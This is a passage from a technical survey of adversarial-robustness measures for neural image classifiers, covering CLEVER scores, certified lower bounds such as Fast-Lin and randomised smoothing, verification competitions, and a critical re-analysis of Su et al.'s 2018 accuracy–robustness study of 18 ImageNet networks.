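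The estimate can also go wrong without warning on a very simple function. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) presents a slower method that encloses the true constant between two proved limits and accounts for rounding errors. The paper uses this method to follow a ReLU network with one input, one output and 3,000 hidden units through training. CLEVER's estimates were nearly always slightly low, by about 1% on average. But at epoch 251 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), CLEVER put the constant at about 127, while the proved value was 2.4456. Its estimates for all the other epochs plotted were below 4.

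No sampled slope can exceed the true constant, so the excess must have come from the fit. Using the largest sampled slope as the estimate would have avoided it. In a classifier, an estimate 52 times too high would make the score 52 times too low, which is a safe error but would still ruin a comparison between two networks. Zhou and colleagues point out that training is random enough that the constant might really have jumped, so only a validated method could establish that the jump was false.

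They also found a weakness in the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis. They tested a tiny network in a region of radius $10^{-7}$, chosen so that linear regions meet there. Rounding errors made the exact method's answer 87% too low, while CLEVER's was 13% too low. This probably doesn't affect the table above, because the exact method's error was less than 0.00001% on a digit network with a radius of 0.001, and Jordan and Dimakis used much larger regions.

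### Why no fast estimator can guarantee its accuracy

A better sampling scheme might reduce these errors on typical networks, but Jordan and Dimakis proved a limit on what any fast method can guarantee. For ReLU networks with $d$ inputs and changes measured in L1 or L-infinity, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate $L$ to within a factor of $d^{1-c}$, for any constant $c > 0$. When $c$ is small, this factor is almost as large as $d$.

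The theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the theorist Lance Fortnow discussed in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). The theorem as printed therefore rests on a false premise, but its conclusion may still hold, depending on what the proof uses.

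The proof uses the hypothesis indirectly, through the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. Jordan and Dimakis turn any given graph into a ReLU network with one input and one main unit for each vertex. A vertex's unit switches on only when its own input is close to +1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two neighbours can't both be on, so the active units always form an independent set. Each active unit can add exactly 1 to the L1 norm of the gradient, and the contributions never cancel. The largest gradient norm therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, so a good approximation of one is a good approximation of the other.

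For the hardness of that problem they cite a result that needs only the assumption that P is not equal to NP. Zuckerman (2007), in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number*, proved that approximating the largest clique in a graph with $n$ vertices to within $n^{1-\epsilon}$ is NP-hard. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, so it becomes an independent set when we swap edges and non-edges, and the same hardness carries over. The theorem therefore stands if P is not equal to NP. (The main text measures $d$ by the size of the network's description, but for graphs with many edges, the proof gives the stated factor only if $d$ counts inputs.)

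The refutation doesn't affect this weaker assumption. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for 3-SAT as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial.

The theorem is about deterministic algorithms and CLEVER draws random samples, but a fast randomised estimator with such a guarantee would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm, which few theorists expect. The result concerns the worst case, so it leaves open how well CLEVER does on networks that people train. It also applies to proved upper bounds on $L$. These bounds are always valid, but any method that computes them quickly must give very loose bounds on some networks.

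The networks in the proof are hard for CLEVER. A graph with 100 vertices, each joined to three others, always has an independent set of at least 25 vertices, so the largest gradient norm of its network is at least 25. A unit switches on only if its own input and those of its three neighbours miss their target values by less than 1/102 in total. If we sample 512,000 points uniformly with every input between −1 and 1, the chance that any of them has a non-zero gradient is about 1 in 800. In almost every run, CLEVER would sample only zero gradients, as with Goodfellow's staircase. But this network consists of ordinary ReLU units, so it has no rounding layer for BPDA to replace.

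## Certified lower bounds and later attack-free scores

The CLEVER score can exceed the minimum distortion because its estimate of the steepest slope may be too low. A certified lower bound avoids this error by using a number proven to be at least as large as the steepest slope, or by bounding the margin directly. Exact verification also gives proofs, but it is too slow for most networks, and faster methods certify a smaller distance than exact verification would.

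### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The oldest certified bound treats the network as a chain of layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together stretch them by at most 12. Luo and colleagues state the general rule: the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. In L2, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and the constant of a ReLU layer is 1. The product limits how fast the logits can change anywhere. Dividing the margin by $\sqrt{2}$ times this product gives a certified distance. (The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the margin is a difference of two logits.)

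The bound is loose because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged and have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The excess also compounds with depth, so overestimating by a factor of 3 per layer gives a bound that is 2,187 times too loose after seven layers.

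In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) reduce the excess by considering only inputs near the image. Some ReLU units can't activate for any of these inputs, so the calculation can leave them out. This raised the certified L2 distance from 0.00051 to 0.052 for one image on an MNIST network, and from 0.00039 to 0.0042 for one image on a CIFAR-10 network. The method also runs on VGG-16, a large ImageNet network, where bounding the Lipschitz constant for one image and one budget took 52 minutes.

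### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Fast-Lin, a method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, bounds the margin without going through a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the input $s$ to a ReLU unit must lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ for every image within the budget. The unit's output then lies between two parallel lines:

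$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,s \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(s) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(s-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range, and the lower line passes through the origin. CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, uses the same upper line but lets the lower line have a different slope, since any slope from 0 to 1 is valid.

A single ReLU unit is enough to compare the methods. Suppose the margin is $1 - 4t + 3\,\text{ReLU}(t)$, where the input change $t$ acts both directly and through the ReLU. The margin is $1 - t$ for positive $t$ and rises as $t$ falls below zero, so it first reaches zero at $t = 1$ and the minimum distortion is 1. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the unit's input ranges from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so both of Fast-Lin's bounding lines have slope 1/2.

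| Method | Lowest margin it allows | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of the parts | $1 - 7\epsilon$ | 0.14 |
| Exact local Lipschitz constant | $1 - 4\epsilon$ | 0.25 |
| Fast-Lin | $1 - 2.5\epsilon$ | 0.40 |
| Lower line with slope 1 | $1 - \epsilon$ | 1.00 |

The first method adds the slopes of the two paths, 4 and 3, as if both changed the margin in the same direction. The local Lipschitz constant is 4, but the margin has that slope only for negative $t$, where it is rising. The linear bounds preserve signs, so the ReLU term can offset part of the direct term. The certified value also depends on the choice of lower line, since a slope of 0 would certify only 0.25.

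In a full network, Fast-Lin works forward from the image. The first layer is linear, so the dual norm gives exact limits $l$ and $u$ for each of its units. Fast-Lin replaces the undecided units with their lines, uses the result to find limits for the next layer, and repeats this layer by layer up to the margin. For a lower bound, it uses a unit's upper line instead of its lower one when the next weight is negative. The final result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, and the dual norm gives its smallest value within the budget. If that value is positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction to the class in question. A binary search then finds the largest budget for which the value is positive. Each undecided unit loosens the limits for every later layer.

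The same paper introduces Fast-Lip, a certified counterpart to CLEVER. For each input coordinate, Fast-Lip bounds the largest gradient entry that any combination of undecided units could produce, then takes the dual norm of these bounds. The result is never smaller than the true maximum gradient norm, though it may be larger because the gradient usually can't reach all the bounds at once. Dividing the margin by it therefore gives a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

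### Certified bounds, CLEVER and exact distances compared

Weng and colleagues compared the methods on small MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, averaging over 100 images with random targets. Reluplex supplied exact distances for L-infinity. They used the CW attack for L-infinity and L2, and EAD for L1. The "linear program" column gives a certified bound that takes much longer to compute.

| Layers, norm | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | Linear program | CLEVER | Exact | Attack |
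|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, L-infinity | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 2, L2 | 0.628 | 0.606 | 0.918 | 0.843 | – | 1.196 |
| 2, L1 | 3.93 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 5.86 | – | 11.48 |
| 3, L-infinity | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 3, L2 | 0.465 | 0.327 | 0.710 | 0.733 | – | 1.226 |
| 3, L1 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 3.57 | 4.99 | – | 10.72 |

Where exact distances exist, the average CLEVER score is about 55% of the average minimum distortion, and the better of the two fast bounds is 34% to 40% of it. The attack came closer, with averages 4% and 19% too high, although Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as close to the true minimum. In the second row, the average lower bound proven by the linear program is larger than the average CLEVER score. This is possible because CLEVER estimates the bound that follows from the steepest slope, and other methods can prove larger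 bounds.

On larger networks, neither Reluplex nor the slower linear program was feasible. The L-infinity averages were:

| Network | Product of norms | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.00263 | 0.0308 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.00007 | 0.0222 | 0.072 | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00001 | 0.0082 | 0.079 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.0017 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
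| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

The attack distance is about 4 times Fast-Lin's bound with two layers and 21 times with six layers. CLEVER is between 48% and 70% of the attack distance, but without exact values, it is unknown how many of those scores are too high. The product of norms gives a better bound in L2, where it was 0.177 on the four-layer MNIST network, compared with 0.189 for Fast-Lin.

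Even a loose certified lower bound can show that a defense helped if it exceeds the distance at which an attack fooled the undefended network. On the adversarially trained three-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin certified an average distance of 0.173 for random targets. CW fooled the undefended network at an average distance of 0.148. If the two sets of test images are comparable, adversarial training must have raised the average minimum distortion, however good or bad the attack was. Defensive distillation raised the certified average only from 0.022 to 0.038, which is below 0.148 and so doesn't prove that distillation helped.

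Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the L1 minimum distortion of a ReLU network with $n$ units to within a factor of about $\ln n$. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element. In the simplest version of the proof, each input stands for a set and each hidden unit for an element, and the output turns positive only when the chosen inputs cover every element. The minimum distortion then equals the number of sets in the smallest cover.

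### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, certifies a different classifier from the one it starts with. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no L2 change smaller than

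$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

alters the smoothed label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) restate this radius in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*.) If 90% of noisy copies get one label and 10% another, $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of 0.64. The original network may still have an adversarial example much closer to the image.

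The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 1.9. CLEVER also relies on random samples, but it needs the largest gradient norm in a region, and the samples may have missed it. Smoothing needs only a proportion, whose error can be bounded with standard statistics, so the user can choose how small the risk of a false certificate should be.

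### The networks that verifiers attempt

CROWN's descendants now do well at verifying unsmoothed networks. The main comparison is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run each tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, tightens its bound by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines with gradient ascent. If the bound is still too loose, it splits an undecided ReLU into "on" and "off" cases and bounds each separately. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

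The image classifiers in the 2026 competition varied widely in size:

| Images | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 138 million |

Tools attempt networks of these sizes, but a task's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved it. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which tends to make a network easier to verify. The transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and their tasks allow changes of at most 1/255 in L-infinity.

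The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes declares a property true after sampling the network's outputs and searching for extremes. Its developer calls those answers high-confidence but unsound, a description that also fits CLEVER. Even a sound proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can therefore be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

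### Second-order CLEVER

Other researchers kept CLEVER's approach of scoring a network without attacking it. Weng and colleagues added curvature to the calculation. Let $\gamma$ be the margin at the image, $b$ the dual norm of its gradient there, and $a$ the largest curvature (the norm of the matrix of second derivatives) within radius $R$. A change of size $d$ then leaves a margin of at least $\gamma - bd - \frac{1}{2}ad^2$. This stays non-negative up to

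$$\min\left(\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a},\; R\right).$$

(The theorem as printed uses the ordinary norm for $b$, but its proof uses the dual norm. The two agree in L2, the only case that Weng and colleagues tested.)

For the single-input margin $1 - 5t - 20t^2$, $b$ is 5 and $a$ is 40. The formula gives 0.131, exactly where the margin reaches zero, while the best first-order bound is 0.108. But the second-order bound isn't always better, because a small region of sharp curvature can make $a$ very large while hardly changing the steepest slope.

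In practice $a$ has to be estimated, which Weng and colleagues do with the same extreme value fit as before. The resulting score is no more a guarantee than the first-order one. They tested it on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh units:

| Target | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with a larger second-order score | CW distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |
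| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |

The averages are fairly close, but the scores for single images often aren't. The larger score exceeded the smaller by 44% to 77% on average, depending on the target and on which score was larger. Both averages are only 14% to 26% of the CW distance.

The theorem requires a twice-differentiable function, which excludes ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its curvature is zero at almost every sampled point and the estimate of $a$ would be zero. The score would then reduce to the margin divided by the slope at the image, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

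### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho proposed GREAT Score in 2023 to rate a whole classifier instead of single images. It draws images from a generative model, a network trained to produce new images that resemble a dataset, and averages a score computed from the classifier's outputs on them. It runs no attack and needs no gradients. The result is intended as a lower bound on the average minimum L2 distortion over the images the generator can produce. An average of 0.5 could come from images that all have a minimum distortion of 0.5, or from equal numbers at 0 and 1. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee the robustness of any particular image, and it extends to real photographs only as far as the generated images resemble them.

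### The Fisher-information score

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring how quickly the class probabilities change near an image. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, the Fisher information matrix is

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k \, \nabla \log p_k \, (\nabla \log p_k)^\top.$$

The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much the old and new probabilities differ. For a small change $\delta$, it is about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$, so the largest eigenvalue of $F$ measures the effect of the worst small change of a given L2 length. Zhang and colleagues average this eigenvalue over images, and a lower average means greater robustness. They also report the average of its reciprocal, for which higher is better. $F$ has rank at most the number of classes, so they can find the eigenvalue without building the full matrix, which has a row and a column for every pixel value.

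The score depends on the network's confidence, which can change when robustness doesn't. With two classes, the eigenvalue is $p(1-p)$ times the squared gradient norm of the margin. In the linear example with a margin of 1 and a gradient of (3, 4), the eigenvalue is 4.9. Multiplying both logits by ten doesn't change any label or the minimum distortion of 0.2, but it lowers the eigenvalue to 0.11, so the classifier appears about 43 times more robust. CLEVER doesn't have this problem because it divides the margin by its slope.

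Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with CLEVER and with attack success rates on four CIFAR-10 networks. They use the name CLEVER for the gradient norm, without the margin, so higher values mean *less* robustness.

| Network | Gradient norm ("CLEVER") | Average eigenvalue | Average reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.93 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 55% | 95% |
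| ResNet-18 | 1.99 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 23% | 89% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39% | 97% |
| VGG-16 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14% | 56% |

The average eigenvalue ranks the networks in the same order as the gradient norm, and the average reciprocal ranks them in the same order as CW. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their scores can replace CLEVER and CW to some extent. That conclusion rests on only four networks, and the two Fisher scores rank ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 in opposite orders. The conflict is sharper across datasets. Of three ResNet-18 networks trained on different datasets, the one trained on medical images is the least robust by the average eigenvalue but the most robust by the average reciprocal. VGG-16's average reciprocal of 97,685.6 probably comes from a few images with near-certain predictions, which can dominate such an average.

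Another test compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained on CW examples. The training reduced the average eigenvalue by 66% and CW's success rate by 68%, but PGD still succeeded on 87% of images. Computing the score on ResNet-18 took almost three times as long as running the CW attack, which Zhang and colleagues limited to 20 steps.

Another June 2026 paper, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues), uses the name CLEVER for the average L2 distance between all pairs in a set of 100 samples from one class of network traffic. The formula contains no margin, gradient or prediction, so it gives the same value for every classifier on the same samples. The reported scores range from below 1.5 for reconnaissance traffic to above 8.0 for brute-force attacks. They measure how spread out the data are and can't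 be compared with scores from the original CLEVER method.

### Probabilistic robustness

All the distances so far concern the worst change within some budget. Probabilistic robustness instead asks how often a *random* change causes an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an image $x$ with true label $y$ as

$$\text{PR}(x, \gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[F(x+\delta) = y\right],$$

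where $F(x+\delta)$ is the predicted label (not the Fisher matrix) and $\delta$ is drawn from a chosen distribution of changes no larger than $\gamma$.

An image can have an almost perfect probabilistic robustness score and still be easy to attack, because image networks tolerate random changes far larger than the smallest adversarial one. Probabilistic robustness suits sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody chooses, if the assumed distribution matches the real one. It is the wrong measure when an attacker is searching for the rare changes that cause misclassification.

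PRBench compares 13 training methods using 229 models trained on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved both probabilistic robustness (to random changes) and worst-case robustness (to attacks) more than methods designed for random changes did. Those methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images but gave less protection against attacks.

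## How Su et al. (2018) combined the estimators on 18 ImageNet models

Su and colleagues compared the accuracy and estimated robustness of 18 networks from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether image classifiers had lost robustness as they gained accuracy. The oldest network, AlexNet (2012), misclassifies 43.1% of images, while the most accurate, NASNet (2017), misclassifies 17.3%.

### The networks, the images and the estimators

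The 18 networks belong to seven families, each with its own basic architecture:

| Family | Networks | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 60 | 56.9% |
| VGG | 2 | 138 to 144 | 71.1% to 71.5% |
| Inception | 5 | 6.7 to 56.1 | 69.8% to 80.4% |
| ResNet | 3 | 25.7 to 60.6 | 75.6% to 77.8% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 8.2 to 29.0 | 74.9% to 77.6% |
| MobileNet | 3 | 0.5 to 4.3 | 41.5% to 70.9% |
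| NASNet | 1 | 88.9 | 82.7% |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. These are ordinary networks that their designers trained for accuracy, not to resist attacks. (The paper lists the three MobileNets as having 128, 160 and 224 layers, but those numbers are the side lengths of their input images in pixels.)

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and used them for every network, leaving out the ones that the network in question misclassified. They ran untargeted attacks and two kinds of targeted attack, one with a random target and one with the least likely label. CLEVER needs much more computation, so they ran it on only 100 of the images. The estimators did different jobs:

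| Method | Success rate | Distance or score | Transfer to other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | – | Yes |
| BIM | Yes | L-infinity distance | Yes |
| CW | Yes | L2 distance | Yes |
| EAD | Yes | – | Yes |
| CLEVER | – | L2 score | – |

The study estimates robustness from both above and below only in the L2 norm. For L-infinity it gives only upper bounds, and it reports no L1 distances, although EAD is designed to find small L1 changes.

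Su and colleagues also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to check that their least likely labels were unrelated to the true ones. In 96.6% of cases the two labels were more than five steps apart.

### Success rates and the fixed logit gap

FGSM reached a random target on fewer than 3% of images at every setting. BIM reached its target on most images for every network after 10 iterations. CW and EAD nearly always succeeded on almost all the networks when the confidence parameter $\kappa$ was zero.

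Raising $\kappa$ to 40, which required the target's logit to lead by at least 40, spread out the success rates but did not make them a useful measure of robustness. The rate on MobileNet-0.50-160 was close to zero, which would rank that network among the most robust, even though it was one of the most vulnerable by attack distance.

Su and colleagues explain that the range of the logits differs between networks. Suppose two networks give every image the same label, but the first has logits ten times as large. Their minimum distortions are identical. A gap of 40 between the first network's logits corresponds to a gap of 4 between the second's, so an attack with $\kappa = 40$ could succeed every time on the first and never on the second. A tester who wants a harder attack should reduce the budget rather than raise $\kappa$, since budgets are comparable across networks with the same input size.

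### Transfer between networks

An attacker without access to a network can make adversarial examples on a different one and hope that they transfer. Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of networks (18 × 17). They measured the share of one network's untargeted adversarial examples that a second network misclassified, and the share of its targeted examples for which the target label was among the second network's five highest-scoring labels. Untargeted examples transferred much better.

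The two VGG networks produced the most transferable examples with every attack. Most other examples fooled only networks of the same family. With untargeted BIM, transfer was close to 100% between networks of different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families. Transfer could be one-sided, as examples from VGG-16 worked well on Inception-v2 but not the other way round. Su and colleagues suggest that VGG examples transfer well because later networks grew out of VGG's simple design, but they didn't test this. They also propose that an attacker could identify a hidden network's family by seeing which family's examples fool it.

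FGSM had the highest untargeted transfer rate, followed by BIM, EAD and CW, which is almost the reverse of how well they find small changes. BIM also transferred better with fewer iterations. An attack that follows one network's boundary closely finds a change that fools that network and few others, so a high transfer rate does not indicate a tight upper bound. Su and colleagues also ran BIM transfer at large budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Even the smallest is several times the distance BIM typically needed on the network it was attacking.

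Some of the untargeted rates are probably too high, because their definition counts any image that the second network gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. NASNet classifies 82.7% of images correctly and the smallest MobileNet 41.5%, so the MobileNet must misclassify at least 49.8% of the images that NASNet gets right. Those images would count as transferred even if the attack changed nothing. The finding about VGG is more reliable, because it compares different sources against the same receiving networks.

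### Distance against accuracy

For the main comparison, Su and colleagues searched for the smallest successful BIM budget and the best weight $\lambda$ for CW, and averaged the resulting distances. They then picked out the six networks on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the study was both more accurate and more robust. These were AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. With $e$ for the classification error (1 minus accuracy), the lines they fitted to these six for random targets are:

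$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{BIM, L-infinity:} \quad & (2.9 \ln e + 6.2) \times 10^{-2} \\
\text{CW, L2 per pixel:} \quad & (1.1 \ln e + 2.1) \times 10^{-5} \\
\text{CLEVER, L2 per pixel:} \quad & (4.6 \ln e + 12.5) \times 10^{-6}
\end{aligned}
$$

AlexNet's error is 0.431, whose natural logarithm is −0.842, so the BIM line gives (−2.44 + 6.2) × 10⁻² = 0.038. NASNet's error is 0.173, with logarithm −1.754, and the line gives (−5.09 + 6.2) × 10⁻² = 0.011. On the usual 256-step pixel scale, those are changes of about ten steps and three steps. The same calculation for all six networks gives:

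| Network | Accuracy | BIM line | CW line (× 10⁻⁶) | CLEVER line (× 10⁻⁶) | CLEVER ÷ CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.038 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 0.026 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.8% | 0.018 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 0.015 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.011 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

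These values lie on the lines, and the measured averages differ from them somewhat. For example, Su and colleagues write that halving the error reduces the L-infinity distance by about 0.02, or roughly 60% of AlexNet's distance. That would put AlexNet's measured distance near 0.033, rather than the line's 0.038.

They call the pattern a linear scaling law and conclude that networks lose robustness when designers pursue accuracy alone. They recommend that designers compare new networks with this frontier. The results for least likely targets agree, with AlexNet again the most robust and NASNet the most vulnerable.

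Su et al. (2018) also conclude that architecture affects robustness more than size does. AlexNet and Inception-ResNet-v2 have similar numbers of parameters, 60 and 56 million, but AlexNet's fitted BIM distance is two and a half times as large. MobileNet-0.50-160 has only 1.4 million parameters and is among the most vulnerable networks. Networks in the same family had similar robustness whatever their size. But families also differ in input size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

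### How much the frontier can show

A Pareto frontier slopes downwards by definition, because it excludes any network that is both less accurate and less robust than another. The three lines would therefore have sloped downwards even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated across the 18 networks.

Six of the 18 networks are on the frontier, which is weak evidence of a real trade-off. If the two properties were unrelated, an average of about 3.5 networks would be on the frontier, and there would be six or more about 8% of the time.

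Accuracy seems to predict robustness poorly for the networks off the frontier. MobileNet-0.50-160 has 59.1% accuracy, close to AlexNet's 56.9%. The BIM line would give it a distance of 0.036, nearly the highest of all, but it is one of the easiest networks to fool. The trend reverses within some families. Su and colleagues found that deeper ResNets, which are also more accurate (75.6%, 77.0% and 77.8%), were slightly more robust in L-infinity.

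It is hard to establish from six points that the relationship with error is logarithmic. The error falls only by a factor of 2.5 from AlexNet to NASNet. Over that range, a straight line in the error, drawn through the same two endpoints, stays within 0.003 of the BIM line. AlexNet seems to lie about that far from the BIM line.

The lines also can't continue much further, because a distance can't be negative. The CW line reaches zero at an accuracy of about 85%, and the BIM line at about 88%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ImageNet accuracy had reached 91.0% by 2022. The relation must flatten out before that level, so at most it describes these networks in this range.

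One of the supplementary fits also looks wrong. The paper prints the same BIM line, $(4.3 \ln e + 8.5) \times 10^{-2}$, for two different experiments, one with random targets on the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly and the other with least likely targets on the main set. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. The CW lines for the two experiments differ, and both slope the same way as the main CW line.

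### Dividing L2 by the number of pixels

The networks take images of different sizes, so Su and colleagues divide each L2 distance by the number of pixels to make the distances comparable. This overcorrects. Changing each of $n$ pixel values by $s$ gives an L2 distance of $s\sqrt{n}$, so dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ would recover $s$. Dividing by $n$ instead gives $s/\sqrt{n}$, which is smaller for larger images. A network that takes larger images will therefore look less robust even if an attacker has to change each pixel by the same amount.

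Dividing by $n$ exaggerates the trade-off, because the most accurate networks in the study tend to take larger images. AlexNet's input is 227 by 227 pixels and NASNet's is 331 by 331. On the CW line, AlexNet's distance is 6.9 times NASNet's. The factor would be 4.7 with division by $\sqrt{n}$ and 3.2 with no division, so AlexNet's distance would still be much larger. The L-infinity distances need no division, and AlexNet's is 3.4 times NASNet's.

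### An estimated lower bound above the upper bound

CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the minimum distortion and CW gives an upper bound, so the CLEVER line ought to stay below the CW line. It starts below but is much flatter. In units of 10⁻⁶, the two are equal when

$$11 \ln e + 21 = 4.6 \ln e + 12.5,$$

which gives $\ln e = -1.33$, an error of 26.5% and an accuracy of 73.5%. Eleven of the 18 networks are more accurate than that. At NASNet's accuracy, the estimated lower bound is 2.6 times the upper bound. This is a calculation from the formulas printed under the plots, not a comparison of the plotted averages, and Su and colleagues don't discuss it.

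Rounding alone can't explain the crossing. It could shift the crossing, because the coefficients have only two or three digits and the CW line near NASNet is a small difference between two much larger numbers. But even if every coefficient were rounded in the direction that most favours CLEVER, the crossing would rise only to 78.7%, and Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet would still lie beyond it.

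The averages also cover different images, up to 1,000 for CW and 100 for CLEVER, so a CLEVER average above the CW average doesn't prove that any single image has a score above its attack distance. But 100 randomly chosen images are unlikely to be 2.6 times as hard to fool as the full set. If they were harder in general, the CLEVER average should also be too high for AlexNet, but the ratio there is only 0.7.

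A more serious possibility is that the two quantities were divided by different numbers, which could change which is larger. The paper divides L2 distances by the pixel count but doesn't say what it does with CLEVER scores. *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which reproduces the three plots, describes both L2 quantities as per pixel. But a colour image has three values per pixel. If the CLEVER scores were divided by the number of pixels and the CW distances by the number of values, the scores would be three times too large relative to the distances. Correcting for that would put the CLEVER line below the CW line for all 18 networks.

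The original CLEVER experiments allow a rough check. For Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, they gave an average score of 0.466 and an average CW distance of 0.595 for random targets. In units of 10⁻⁶, the score comes to 5.2 if divided by the number of pixels and 1.7 if divided by three times that number, and the CLEVER line gives 5.5. For the CW distance the two divisors give 6.7 and 2.2, while the CW line gives 4.3. So the scores were probably divided by the pixel count, but the CW distances could have been divided by either. (Inception-v3 isn't one of the six fitted networks, so it needn't lie on the lines.)

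If the divisors were the same, the most likely explanation is that CLEVER is too high for the more accurate networks. That would fit the original experiments, where 15% to 25% of the L2 scores for Inception-v3 exceeded the CW distance. Publishing the undivided score and distance for each image would settle the question.

### What the agreement between estimators is worth

AlexNet is much more robust than NASNet on all three measures, so the gap is unlikely to come from one choice of norm or a quirk of one search.

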